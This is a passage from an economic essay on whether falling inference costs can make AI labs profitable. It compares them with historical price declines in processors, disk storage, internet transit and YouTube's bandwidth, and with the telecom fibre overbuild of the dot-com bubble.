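A lab can't bring this about by stopping releases on its own. Zhang and colleagues' model implies that a leading developer that released nothing new would lose about 87 per cent of its market share within a year. If every developer of closed models stopped, each would still lose about 41 per cent of its share a year to open-weight models. The 41 per cent figure assumes that open-weight models keep improving as fast as the frontier does now. If they depend on distilling closed models, their progress would slow once there were no new closed models to distil.

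OpenAI would have lost money in 2025 even if it had spent nothing on research and kept all its customers. Its other expenses exceeded revenue by $1.7 billion that year and by $0.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Cheaper inference could easily have closed gaps of that size. It would help far more at a company that had stopped competing to develop new models, because the savings would no longer have to offset research spending larger than revenue.

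However, high prices could also end once models stop improving, because the labs that are behind would catch up and A and B would again be selling the same thing. Sevilla and colleagues reply that profits are often high when customers have only a few sellers to choose from. They add that a lab could keep an advantage through secret techniques, more computing power, or models that keep learning from a customer's work and so become harder to replace.

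Customers don't seem very attached to one lab yet. Sacra finds that many companies buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them whenever a new release changes which model is better. Anthropic reports that existing customers' spending grew about ninefold in a year, but that growth reflects greater use of AI as well as loyalty.

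## The comparison with processing power and storage

Processors and disks got cheaper for decades, through price wars and short product lives much like those the AI labs now face. A chart in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide report from the investment firm Bond, shows the prices of electricity, computer memory and a 75-word ChatGPT answer, each as a percentage of its starting price. Bond concludes that AI is getting cheaper faster than the earlier technologies did. However, each line starts in the first year for which Bond had data, which may be long after the product went on sale.

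Another of Bond's charts compares the fall in US consumer prices for information technology since 1989 with the computing used to train notable AI models, which grew 360 per cent a year. Its heading is about falling prices and rising performance, but AI companies have to pay for training, so the AI half of the chart is closer to a record of rising costs.

### Processing power

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus compared the cost of calculation on 253 devices. He measured their speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Adjusted for inflation, the cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with almost all of the decline after the mid-1940s.

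Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 for ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI accelerators developed from. Both studies give logarithmic rates, which the table converts to ordinary percentages.

| Source | What it prices | Period | Fall per year | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
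| Nordhaus | Calculation, whole computers | 1945–1980 | 31% | 1.4 |
| Nordhaus | Calculation, whole computers | 1980–2006 | 47% | 1.9 |
| Coyle and Hampton | Calculation, CPUs | 2000–2005 | 36% | 1.6 |
| Coyle and Hampton | Calculation, CPUs | 2005–2015 | 19% | 1.2 |
| Coyle and Hampton | Calculation, CPUs | 2015–2022 | 3% | 1.03 |
| Coyle and Hampton | Calculation, GPUs | 2006–2015 | 28% | 1.4 |
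| Coyle and Hampton | Calculation, GPUs | 2015–2022 | 17% | 1.2 |

The 3 per cent figure is an average of four tests, and the cost rose on one of them. Without that test, the figure is about 9 per cent, which is still a sharp slowdown.

The cost of calculation fell about 1,700-fold between 1985 and 1995, the fastest decade in Nordhaus's data. At Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold a year, the cost of a fixed AI capability would fall that far in under three years. Bond is therefore probably right about the speed of the decline, although the lowest estimates for AI, at less than twofold a year, are no faster than the decline in computing costs during that decade.

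Most people explain the record by Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. He was making a point about money too. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes his reasoning, which begins with "unit cost falling as the number of components per circuit rises". Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, splits that cost into two parts:

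cost per transistor = cost of processing an area of silicon × area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing made the smallest features on a chip 30 per cent narrower and 30 per cent shorter, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The cost of processing a given area rose only slowly, because manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers, the silicon discs on which they make many chips at once. The cost of a transistor therefore roughly halved with each generation. New generations first arrived every three years, which meant a fall of 21 per cent a year. From the mid-1990s they arrived every two years, which raised the rate to 29 per cent.

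Both parts of the mechanism later weakened. The industry expected a larger wafer around 2012, but it never came into use. Intel's manufacturing generations, which had arrived every two years, were nearly five years apart by the late 2010s. Chips had also stopped getting much faster around 2004, because higher speeds made them too hot. Intel told shareholders in 2015 that its cost per transistor was still falling by more than 20 per cent a year. Flamm finds some of the underlying numbers suspiciously regular, however, and concludes that the decline had slowed across the industry. Nvidia and AMD skipped a manufacturing generation because it offered so little saving.

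More recent evidence also suggests that the cost per transistor has stopped falling. Or-Bach, a chip executive who predicted in 2014 that the decline would end, cites a 2023 talk in which Google's Milind Shah said that this cost had been flat since 28-nanometre chips were introduced. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on TSMC's N5 process and will cost about $11 on its new A16 process.

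The size of that increase is uncertain, partly because outsiders don't know what TSMC charges. For N2, a process between those two, *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* (Tom's Hardware) puts the price above $30,000 per wafer, roughly twice that of N5, while PhoneArena reports $22,000 to $24,000.

Computing on GPUs kept getting cheaper after the cost of a transistor stopped falling, because designers found ways to get more arithmetic out of each transistor. GPUs do a narrow range of work, and do a great deal of it in parallel. So even the hardware savings on inference no longer come mainly from cheaper transistors, the mechanism Moore described.

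### Storage

A gigabyte of storage cost $300,000 in 1981 and 10 cents in 2010, according to The Mary Sue's *The Cost of a Gigabyte Over the Years*. *Farming Hard Drives*, by the online backup company Backblaze, gives a higher 1981 price of over $1 million. On either figure, the price fell by just over 40 per cent a year for about three decades.

A hard drive stores data on spinning platters with a magnetic coating. Manufacturers learned to record more data on each square inch and to fit more platters into the same case. The drive still needs only one motor and one case, so its price rises much more slowly than its capacity. Backblaze paid about $130 for a three-terabyte drive in September 2011 and about $230 for a 16-terabyte one in late 2022. The price per gigabyte had fallen by two-thirds.

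David Rosenthal, who writes about long-term storage, describes how far people came to rely on this trend. "Almost everyone believed that long-term storage was effectively free", he said in a talk that The Register (2014) quotes. The arithmetic behind the belief is simple. If storing some data costs $1 this year and the cost falls by a fraction d every year, then, ignoring interest:

cost of storing it for ever = 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … = 1 ÷ d

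If storing data costs $1 in the first year and the price falls by 35 per cent a year, storing it for ever costs less than $3, so anyone who could pay for three years at the first-year price could pay for ever. If the price falls by 11 per cent a year, the total is about $9. Rosenthal put the historic rate of decline at 30 to 40 per cent in DSHR's Blog (2014) and warned that below about 20 per cent the total becomes much larger and much harder to predict.

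The rate had already dropped by then. In October 2011, floods closed several factories in Thailand, which made a quarter of the world's hard drives. *1TB Hard Drive Prices up 180% in a Month*, by the blogger mrb, tracked the effect in shops. Backblaze paid 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September, and by November the same model cost 8.3 cents per gigabyte. Analysts had expected the market to recover within a year, but the company did not get back to its old price until September 2013.

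Backblaze's *Subscription Updates for Computer Backup* attributes a lasting change in the market to the floods, but DSHR's Blog (2017) dates the slowdown to 2010, before the floods. Backblaze's own purchases don't show which is right, because its costs were still falling about 30 per cent a year until the floods. But the floods can't be the whole explanation. After the price returned to its pre-flood level in 2013, it fell only about 11 per cent a year until November 2022, according to the purchase records in Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*.

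Storage prices rose again in 2026. Niall (2026), who has compared them every June since 2012, found that hard drives and solid-state drives had both more than doubled in price in a year, during the same shortage that made memory for accelerators expensive.

### What inference shares with them

Better processors account for only part of the savings that have made inference cheaper, and denser hard disks account for almost none. Better models have probably contributed more than hardware has. Appenzeller notes that a one-billion-parameter model could outperform a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier, mainly because its developers had trained it on far more text.

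He bases his doubts about the pace on a contrast with the PC era, when people could predict lower prices for as long as transistors kept shrinking. The chip industry published a shared roadmap of what equipment makers needed to have ready and when. Nobody has such a roadmap for making models smaller. Some of the savings also have a limit. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 gives at least a fourfold gain, but another fourfold gain of that kind would leave only one bit per parameter.

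The history of computing suggests that this worry can be overstated. In Nordhaus's series, the cost of calculation kept falling as relays were replaced by vacuum tubes, then transistors, then microprocessors. Moore's law depended on separate advances in optics, materials and wafer size. A decline with many sources may be harder to forecast than one with a single source, but it is less likely to stop all at once.

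Designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014, according to an estimate that Flamm cites, so a manufacturer needs to sell many chips to keep the cost of each one low. A model's development cost also has to be spread over many sales, but its buyers switch to another model within months.

### An unlimited plan for $5 a month

Backblaze offers a close historical parallel to a subscription for an AI model. From 2008 it backed up everything on a customer's computer for $5 a month, however much that was. Its storage cost for each customer was:

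cost per customer = gigabytes stored × cost per gigabyte

If the cost of storing a gigabyte falls by a fraction d in a year, the amount a customer stores can grow by d ÷ (1 − d) before that customer costs more to serve. At the 30 per cent annual fall Backblaze saw before the floods, a customer's data could grow 43 per cent a year. With an annual fall of 11 per cent, it could grow only 12 per cent.

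Backblaze says that for the first few years, growth in customers' data roughly offset the fall in disk prices. Cheaper disks therefore let it store more and more data for the same fee but didn't widen its margin, because its revenue per gigabyte fell about as fast as its cost per gigabyte.

During the drive shortage, Backblaze chose not to raise its fee. It bought cheap external drives, took them out of their cases, and asked friends, relatives and customers to buy drives in shops and send them in. Over two years it spent $2.31 million on disks, about $530,000 more than it would have if prices had kept falling. Buying the same drives as before would have cost another $610,000.

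The fee stayed at $5 until March 2019, when it rose to $6. Backblaze said that storage per customer had grown faster than costs had fallen, despite its savings from custom hardware and from storing duplicate files only once. Some of that growth came from the company's own decisions to remove its limit on file size and speed up backups. It charged $7 from August 2021, and Cloudee's *Backblaze Price Increases Coming* reports a rise to $9 in October 2023. By then the fee had risen 80 per cent, partly because of general inflation, while the price of a gigabyte of disk had fallen almost 90 per cent since 2009.

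The 2021 increase is hard to explain by storage costs alone. Backblaze's *Subscription Changes for Computer Backup* says that the average backup had grown 15 per cent in two years and that some components had become more expensive. But the company's purchase records show disk prices falling about 14 per cent a year between 2017 and 2022. (Backblaze gives 9 per cent, apparently by dividing the total fall by the number of years.) At that average rate, the disk space for a typical backup should have cost about 15 per cent less in 2021 than in 2019. Either disk prices fell unusually slowly in those two years, or the increase mostly paid for other things.

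Backblaze also sells storage by the gigabyte, and it did not raise that price in 2021 because those customers were already paying for their extra data. But metering doesn't protect the seller when the resource gets more expensive. *The Storage Squeeze* (Vervaet, 2026) reports that Backblaze raised the metered price too in 2026, to $6.95 per terabyte a month, as drive prices rose sharply.

ITdaily's *After RAM and PCs* reports that the unlimited plan also no longer covers folders that customers sync with services such as Dropbox. Backblaze gives a technical reason, which is that those services now often leave the customer's computer with only a reference to a file.

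An AI subscription has far more room for growth in usage than this. If the cost of a token of given quality falls 13-fold in a year, a subscriber can use 13 times as many tokens before costing more to serve. But that rate may not last. Backblaze kept its promise for a decade, but after the fall in disk prices slowed, it had to raise its price three times in less than five years.

### Who kept the savings

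Falling costs can do little for a company if its rivals' costs fall too, as the history of memory chips shows. Intel sold the first commercial chips of the type most computers still use as main memory. Their price fell by more than 20 per cent a year, and Intel left the business in 1985 to concentrate on processors, where it had fewer rivals. Samsung and Hynix entered the memory market around that time, and they and Micron now make most of the world's supply.

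Disk makers did not clearly do better. Backblaze cites estimates by the research firm IDC that hard drives worldwide held 0.3 zettabytes of data in 2009 and 1.8 zettabytes in 2022 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). At the prices Backblaze paid, disks to hold this data would have cost about $34 billion in 2009 and $26 billion in 2022. The amount stored grew sixfold while the price per gigabyte fell eightfold, which implies a demand elasticity of about 0.9 if nothing else affected demand. This test is rough because it counts data in storage rather than drives sold each year, but it suggests that cheaper storage need not lead people to spend more on it. The makers also merged, with Seagate taking over Maxtor, once the third-largest, and Western Digital taking over Hitachi's disk business.

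AI hardware sellers are in a much stronger position for now. Bajarin reports gross margins of about 75% for GPUs, so a buyer pays about four times what the chip costs to make. With margins that high, a fall in manufacturing costs may not lower the prices AI labs pay.

Cheap processors helped software companies a lot by bringing them more customers, but they did not change the cost of serving those customers. Someone who ran a word processor in the 1990s had bought the computer and paid for its electricity. If programs became slower and more wasteful, the customer bore the expense, whereas an AI model that needs more computing raises its developer's own costs.

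### The share of each sale

Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a free gigabyte for every user, when a gigabyte of disk cost about $1. A drive lasts several years, and most people took a long time to fill their allowance. Google also had to pay for spare copies, servers and electricity, but the disk space for a free user cost very little compared with what advertising could bring in over those years. OpenAI spent about $5 per free user on inference alone in 2025, and it has to spend that again every year.

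Gmail could therefore have survived if disk prices had never fallen again. The same is true of most businesses that people say benefited from cheap computing, because processing power or storage was a small part of what they sold. Even in a personal computer, the processor was only part of the price. Nordhaus cites a Dell machine that sold for $809 in late 2005 and contained a $218 processor. A free processor would have made the machine at most 27 per cent cheaper.

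A storage company spends a larger share of its revenue on the resource. In the last quarter of 2025, Backblaze had a gross margin of 62 per cent, so it spent 38 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, including disks, data centres and staff. OpenAI spent 57 cents in 2025. On this point the comparison supports the reply, since a company that spends more on a resource saves more when it gets cheaper. If serving costs halved and prices held, Backblaze would gain 19 cents per dollar of revenue and OpenAI would gain 28.

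But Backblaze leaves research on better disks to the companies that make them, whereas OpenAI spent more than its entire revenue on research in 2025. If OpenAI had spent the same share of its revenue on serving customers as Backblaze does, it would have saved about $2.5 billion that year and still lost more than $18 billion.

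## The comparison with bandwidth

Online video is a closer parallel to language models than processors or disks are, because a video company pays to send data every time someone watches. In April 2009, analysts at Credit Suisse estimated that YouTube would lose about $470 million that year, with bandwidth as its largest expense. By 2024, YouTube was making an estimated $7.8 billion a year.

Honovich, in *What Dot.Com Bandwidth Taught Me About the AI Token Cost Panic*, recalls that in the late 1990s a line carrying 1.5 megabits a second cost about $1,000 a month, and companies designed their products around that expense. Over the following decade the expense stopped mattering, and he expects the same to happen with tokens. But his example is about companies that bought bandwidth. Model companies sell tokens, so they are more like the companies that sold bandwidth, which had a much harder time.

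### The price of internet transit

A website or small network pays a larger network to carry its traffic to and from the rest of the internet, a service called transit. Carriers charge a price per megabit per second (Mbps) per month. They usually ignore the busiest 5 per cent of the month and bill for the highest rate in the remainder, so customers pay for close to their peak rate.

William Norton, a co-founder of the data-centre company Equinix, tracked US transit prices by asking people at network operators' conferences what they paid. *Internet Transit Prices* (2010), on his website DrPeering, lists $1,200 per Mbps in 1998 and $5 in 2010, a 240-fold fall, or 37 per cent a year. The page gives an average decline of 61 per cent, which doesn't match the prices it lists. The line Honovich remembers cost about $650 per Mbps, close to Norton's $675 for 2000.

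Norton calls his transit price data "very rough indications" in DrPeering's *What are the historical transit pricing trends?* because he polled only 30 to 50 people at a time and many contracts were confidential. Prices per Mbps were also lower for larger volumes. In *Current street prices for US Internet Transit*, Norton (2004) reported about $125 per Mbps for the smallest customers and $30 for those who bought a thousand times as much.

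Norton's list runs to 2015, but he last updated it in August 2010, so the later prices are projections. He projected 63 cents for 2015, but the research firm TeleGeography found a median of $1.00 in London that year (ISPreview, *The Falling Cost of International Internet Data Transit and its Impact*, 2015). The table uses Norton's prices up to 2010 and TeleGeography's after that. TeleGeography's 2014 price is from FierceTelecom's *TeleGeography*, and its latest is from Boudreau's *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (2026).

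| Year | Price per Mbps per month | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1,200 | United States |
| 2000 | $675 | United States |
| 2003 | $120 | United States |
| 2006 | $50 | United States |
| 2009 | $9 | United States |
| 2010 | $5 | United States |
| 2014 | $1.64 | New York |
| 2015 | $1.00 | London |
| 2026 | $0.08 | Main US and European cities, very large connections |

Transit prices fell about 15,000-fold in 28 years, although the early and late figures cover different sizes of connection. At Epoch AI's rate of 13-fold a year, the cost of a fixed AI capability would fall that far in under four years. Zhu estimates a much slower fall for AI, 40 per cent a year, which is barely faster than transit prices fell up to 2010.

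### Why transit became cheap

An optical fibre can carry many signals at once if each uses a different wavelength of light. A network can therefore multiply a cable's capacity by changing the equipment at its ends, without laying a new cable. DrPeering's *Why do Internet Transit Prices Drop?* lists the falling cost of this equipment among the main causes of falling transit prices. Faster routers also helped lower prices, and TeleGeography attributes recent price cuts partly to carriers' move to 100-gigabit backbones.

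Networks also learned to avoid paying for transit by peering, which means connecting directly to exchange traffic between their own customers, often without payment. Norton thinks cheaper peering lowered transit prices. The network engineer Dave Cohen (2023) doubts that the recent growth of internet exchanges, where networks connect to one another, had much effect on prices, because it didn't replace much transit.

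Competition forced carriers to pass the savings on to customers, especially after they had laid far too much fibre in the dot-com years. Norton reports that carriers who refused to match a lower price lost the business and eventually gave in. They told him every year that "no one is making any money at these prices", but prices kept falling.

Growth in traffic kept carriers' revenue from collapsing. According to Norton, prices usually fell by around 30 per cent a year, while traffic grew by more than 50 per cent. Together, those rates would raise revenue by only about 5 per cent a year (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05), and less if some of the traffic moved to peering.

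The price of long-distance capacity also fell unevenly. Boudreau (2024), in *Bandwidth price erosion accelerating on some routes still stalled on other*, describes several years in which project delays and expensive equipment slowed the decline and some customers wondered whether prices were rising. The decline later resumed on some routes, which suggests that a hardware shortage can interrupt a long fall in costs without ending it.

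### How much YouTube was losing

Google bought YouTube in 2006 for $1.76 billion and never published its costs. Credit Suisse's analysts, Spencer Wang and Kenneth Sena, had to estimate its bandwidth from the size of its audience. Spangler (2009), in *YouTube May Lose $470 Million In 2009*, gives their assumptions:

375 million visitors × 20% watching at the busiest moment × 0.4 Mbps each = 30 million Mbps

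They estimated the bill at $360 million a year, which works out to $1 per Mbps per month. That was a ninth of Norton's price for 2009, so they had already assumed a steep discount.

Credit Suisse's assumption of 75 million viewers at the busiest moment is harder to believe. YouTube was getting a billion page views a day that October, according to Data Center Knowledge's *YouTube's Bandwidth* (2009). If each had been a four-minute video, an average of 2.8 million people would have been watching at any moment. DrPeering's *Video Internet* cites a peak for video traffic of 6.6 times the average, which gives about 18 million viewers at the peak. At $1 per Mbps, serving them would have cost about $88 million a year.

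Network engineers objected to the price instead. Turner (2009), in *YouTube’s Fine*, pointed out that an internet provider whose customers watched a lot of YouTube would save money by connecting directly to Google. Google could therefore send much of its traffic without paying for transit, though it still had to pay for data centres and a private fibre network. Credit Suisse later allowed for these direct connections, known as peering, but lowered its estimate only to about $300 million, according to Next TV's *YouTube's Bandwidth Bill Estimated At $300M For 2009*.

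In June the consulting firm RampRate published a much lower estimate of the loss. *Guessing game* (Liedtke 2009) compares it with Credit Suisse's estimate. RampRate accepted Credit Suisse's figures for revenue, content, commissions and overhead, and disagreed only about the cost of storing and delivering the videos. It assumed that Google had negotiated cheap deals with carriers and saved money with its own technology.

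| 2009 estimate, $ million | Credit Suisse | RampRate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 241 | 241 |
| Content, advertising commissions and overhead | 332 | 332 |
| Bandwidth, hardware, software and data centres | 380 | 83 |
| Operating loss | 471 | 174 |
| Operating loss if storage and delivery were free | 91 | 91 |

RampRate's lower estimate was probably closer to the truth. Google's finance chief, Patrick Pichette, said outsiders often exaggerated its costs because they used standard industry prices, while "we build everything from scratch". But RampRate thought Google benefited from the belief that YouTube was losing a lot of money, because this helped it negotiate with film and music companies. If so, Google had little reason to correct the higher figure.

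Free delivery would not have made YouTube profitable in 2009 on either estimate. IP Carrier's *Bandwidth is YouTube's Main Cost Driver* (2009) reports that Credit Suisse expected YouTube to spend $260 million on content alone, more than its revenue. OpenAI had the same problem with research in 2025. But YouTube's revenue figure was uncertain too. Technologizer's *Is YouTube a Massive Money Loser?* (2009) cites other forecasts of $120 million and $500 million. With $500 million in revenue, YouTube would have made a small profit on RampRate's cost estimate.

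### What made YouTube profitable

YouTube took in about $4 billion in 2014 and was "roughly break-even", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MarTech's *YouTube “Roughly Break Even” Even With A Billion Users*. The research firm MoffettNathanson estimates that YouTube made an operating profit of $7.8 billion on revenue of $54.2 billion in 2024, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Could Be Worth $550 Billion*. Alphabet, which owns YouTube, still doesn't publish its profit, but Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai, said in *Q4 earnings call* that YouTube's 2025 revenue was more than $60 billion. YouTube's advertising revenue grew 9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cobb (2026) in *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*.

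YouTube broke even because its revenue, most of it from advertising, rose faster than its costs, which grew from at most $711 million in 2009 to about $4 billion in 2014. In 2009 few of its videos carried advertisements, but Credit Suisse estimated a margin of more than 35 per cent on those that did, so YouTube needed to sell advertising on more of what people were already watching.

Cheaper delivery made that growth affordable. Digital TV Europe's *YouTube still ‘roughly break-even’ for Google* reports that viewing time grew 50 per cent in 2014. If it grew at that rate every year from 2009 and the data sent per hour doubled, traffic would have grown about fifteenfold by 2014. If RampRate's figure of $83 million was also right, storage and delivery would have cost about $1.25 billion in 2014 at 2009 unit costs, or about $230 million if unit costs fell as fast as transit prices. On these assumptions,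 YouTube would have lost about $1 billion in 2014 without cheaper delivery.

Better compression had a less direct effect on profit, because YouTube used much of the saving to improve the picture. It introduced a video format, VP9, that needed about half as much data as other formats. OSnews' *VP9 faster better buffer free YouTube videos* quotes a YouTube post saying that people watched more than 25 billion hours of VP9 video in a year, and that billions of those hours would not have been in high definition without VP9. The Register reported in 2015 that ultra-high-definition uploads had also tripled in a year.

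Larger screens raised the traffic per viewer further. Television had become the main way Americans watched YouTube at home by May 2025, according to Alphabet's *Neal Mohan Chief Executive Officer of YouTube* (2025). A viewer who streams at 4 Mbps uses ten times as much data as Credit Suisse assumed in 2009. At the 2009 transit price, the capacity for one viewer at the busiest time would have cost $3.60 a month at Credit Suisse's assumed rate. At the 2026 price, the capacity for a 4 Mbps stream costs 32 cents a month. The cost per viewer has fallen 11-fold, while the price per megabit has fallen more than 110-fold.

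YouTube also had an owner that could afford to wait for it to become profitable. Google made a profit of $4.2 billion in 2008, and YouTube's estimated losses for 2009 were between 4 and 11 per cent of that. Those losses were between 0.7 and 2 times YouTube's revenue, comparable to OpenAI's 1.6 times in 2025, but OpenAI has no profitable parent company to cover its losses.

### A video service with a different main cost

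Cheap delivery helps little when most of a business's spending goes elsewhere, as with YouTube TV, a separate subscription service that resells live television channels and has to pay the networks for them. MoffettNathanson estimated that it lost $300 million in 2023 and expected it to make a profit of $200 million in 2024, according to Broadcast and CableSat. The Streamable's *YouTube TV Set to Post a Profit for the First Time* reports that 2024 would be its first profitable year.

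Bandwidth can't explain YouTube TV's 2023 loss. If all eight million subscribers had watched at once at 10 Mbps, they would have needed 80 million Mbps. Transit probably cost about 14 cents per Mbps per month then, judging by the 2026 price and the recent rate of decline. The bill would have been about $134 million a year, less than half the loss, and the real bill must have been much smaller.

### The three conditions

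YouTube kept the benefit of cheaper bandwidth because advertisers paid it for viewers' attention, and a fall in bandwidth costs gave them no reason to pay less. Transit carriers sold the bandwidth itself, so their prices fell along with their costs. OpenAI resembles YouTube when it shows advertisements to free users, but it resembles a carrier when it sells tokens to developers. Anthropic relies mainly on customers who pay by use, so it is mostly in the carriers' position. It has an advantage over them because its customers will pay more for a better model, whereas Norton met few transit buyers who complained about the quality of cheap transit.

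Extra use also threatened YouTube less than it threatens a model company that charges flat fees, because people who watch for longer see more advertisements. Sharper video costs more to send and may bring in no extra revenue, but a person can watch only so many hours a day and see only so much detail. Agent use has no such limit, because a subscriber can run several agents at once and leave them working overnight.

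YouTube did not meet the condition on other spending in 2009, but did later, once its revenue had outgrown its other costs. Uploaders helped by mostly making videos at their own expense. They may receive a share of the advertising revenue, but that cost rises only when YouTube earns more. A lab, by contrast, has to pay for research before it knows whether the resulting model will sell.

### Copying a video and computing an answer

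A video company and a model company both make something expensive once and then pay for each use:

cost per view = cost of making and encoding the video ÷ number of views + cost of sending one copy

cost per answer = cost of training the model ÷ number of answers + cost of computing one answer

YouTube converts each upload into nine resolutions, as Jon Peddie Research's *Real men have transcoders ask Google* explains. This takes so much computing that Google designed its own chip for it. ETCentric's *New Google Chip Streamlines Video Transcoding on YouTube* (2021) reports that the chip was 20 to 33 times as efficient as Google's previous system. But YouTube converts each video once, however many people watch it. After that, it only has to send copies, and it can keep popular videos close to viewers so that the data doesn't travel far.

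A language model usually has to compute a new answer for each request, because people ask different questions about different documents. Prompt caching saves some repeated work on the input, but the model still has to generate the reply. A video service can spread the cost of encoding a video over everyone who watches it, but a thousand people who ask for summaries of their own contracts need a thousand separate computations, even if batching makes each one cheaper.

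In RIPE's *The Next Wave*, Norton models a company that delivers 8.64 million films a month, each 1.5 gigabytes. At $10 per Mbps, transit costs $1.6 million of a total monthly bill of $1.73 million, or 20 cents per film. At the 2026 price of 8 cents per Mbps, transit would cost $12,800. If servers, staff and everything else cost the same as before, each film would cost 1.7 cents to deliver, and transit would be 9 per cent of that. The 125-fold fall in the price of bandwidth would therefore lower the total cost 12-fold.

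If a model company charged Claude Opus 4.7's list price and earned a 75 per cent gross margin, computing a 750-word answer about a 3,000-word document would cost it about 1.1 cents, roughly two-thirds of the cost of delivering a film. Sending the answer, which is about five kilobytes of text, would cost almost nothing.

Video companies also pay only part of the cost of delivering their videos. Viewers pay their own internet providers, which have a reason to connect to YouTube for free because their customers want to watch it. Nobody has a similar reason to compute OpenAI's or Anthropic's tokens for free. Customers can do the computing themselves by running an open-weight model on their own machines, but then the model company loses the sale.

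## The comparison with the dot-com bubble

In the late 1990s investors paid very high prices for almost any company connected with the internet. Share prices began to collapse in March 2000 and many of the companies failed, but internet use kept growing every year. Critics of the AI industry cite the crash as a warning that investors will lose their money, as in the title of Zitron's *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble* (2026). Defenders find the comparison reassuring because the internet and much of its equipment survived the crash.

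*What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) describes a crash like the one in fibre-optic networks, in which investors suffer huge losses and utilities and infrastructure funds may buy assets cheaply. Someone who watched online videos in 2006 didn't need the company that had laid the cable to be solvent. The reassurance that infrastructure outlasts a crash and the operating-cost objection can therefore both be right, because the objection is about whether today's model companies can make money.

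### Why carriers built too much

In April 1998 a US Commerce Department paper stated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. It cited UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by the phone company WorldCom. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko quotes the paper in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (Odlyzko, 2010). In a later message, he explains that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole internet.

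Odlyzko had shown during the boom that the claim was impossible. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold a year, or almost 17 million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. By then, Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth*, each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 megabits a second around the clock. Most had modems that could carry about a fiftieth of that, and they typically went online for less than an hour a day. Apart from a burst in 1995 and 1996, actual traffic was roughly doubling every year.

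Extra network capacity didn't create much extra demand. When the Swiss academic network SWITCH tripled the capacity of its crowded link to the United States in late 1998, traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth rate.

The internet also used only a tenth of the capacity of US long-distance networks in 1997. The table applies the growth rates in Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* to the following four years, with total demand in 1997 set to 100.

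| Use | 1997 | Growth per year | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and other data | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Voice | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold. Over the same period, carriers laid cable that increased the miles of fibre fivefold, and new equipment multiplied the capacity of each fibre by 100, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. If internet traffic really had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown 25,000-fold and exceeded even this capacity.

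### The fibre that nobody used

Deseret News reported in 2001 that companies had laid 100 million miles of fibre worldwide in two years and spent $35 billion on networks, but that only 5 per cent of the fibre in the ground was active. Such figures measured different things. Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, reports that the bank Merrill Lynch put average use of US network capacity at 3 per cent but estimated that 35 per cent of carriers' fibre was "lit", meaning that it had working equipment at its ends. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites a TeleGeography estimate that 10 per cent of fibres carried traffic, on 10 per cent of their channels, which works out at 1 per cent of what all the fibres could have carried.

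Networks need spare capacity for busy periods, so low average use doesn't prove waste. Merrill Lynch put normal average use at 15 per cent. After changing its method to include backup capacity, it estimated average use in 2000 at 6.6 per cent. By that measure, the networks already running had about twice the capacity they needed, and the much larger surplus was in fibre that nobody had yet connected.

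The fibre maker OFS Fitel predicted a capacity shortage as late as 2002. Average use that year was 10.7 per cent of capacity, and OFS Fitel assumed that peak use was ten times the average, or 107 per cent of capacity. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were only five or six times the average, which would have left more than a third of the capacity free at peak times. Prices fitted Merrill Lynch's estimate better. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) reports that the price of capacity between major US and European cities had fallen by about 70 per cent in each of the previous three years, or 97 per cent in total, and that capacity was selling at or below cost.

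Global Crossing, which built a network across 27 countries, failed even though it had forecast demand sensibly. *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023) explains that its business plan assumed traffic would double every year, which it did. But the company expected rivals to struggle to get undersea fibre, permits and cable-laying ships. Many got them, encouraged by the myth that traffic was growing much faster. In 2001 Global Crossing raised $1 billion and called its network "fully funded", and 221 days later it declared bankruptcy. Its shareholders got nothing, although its founder had sold about $700 million of shares before the collapse, according to *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past* (Sharp, 2026).

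WorldCom followed in July 2002 with what was then the largest American bankruptcy. It had recorded billions of dollars in fees it paid to other carriers as investment instead of running costs, which made it look profitable.

Buyers then got some of the networks very cheaply. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5 per cent of Global Crossing when the company came out of bankruptcy in 2003. In 2011 the carrier Level 3 agreed to buy all of Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including its debt. Websites such as YouTube also benefited because internet transit kept getting cheaper.

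Sharp writes that much of Global Crossing's network is still in use. Odlyzko's impression, however, is that carriers never lit much of the fibre they laid around 2000 because better fibre became available, though he says he would like to check this against real data. Carriers often laid four ducts and filled only one, and some later pulled the newer fibre through the empty ducts, so for them the trench was worth more than the original cable.

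Falling technology costs did decide what happened to the carriers, but by ruining them, because competition passed the whole saving on to customers.

### Webvan, Amazon and Uber

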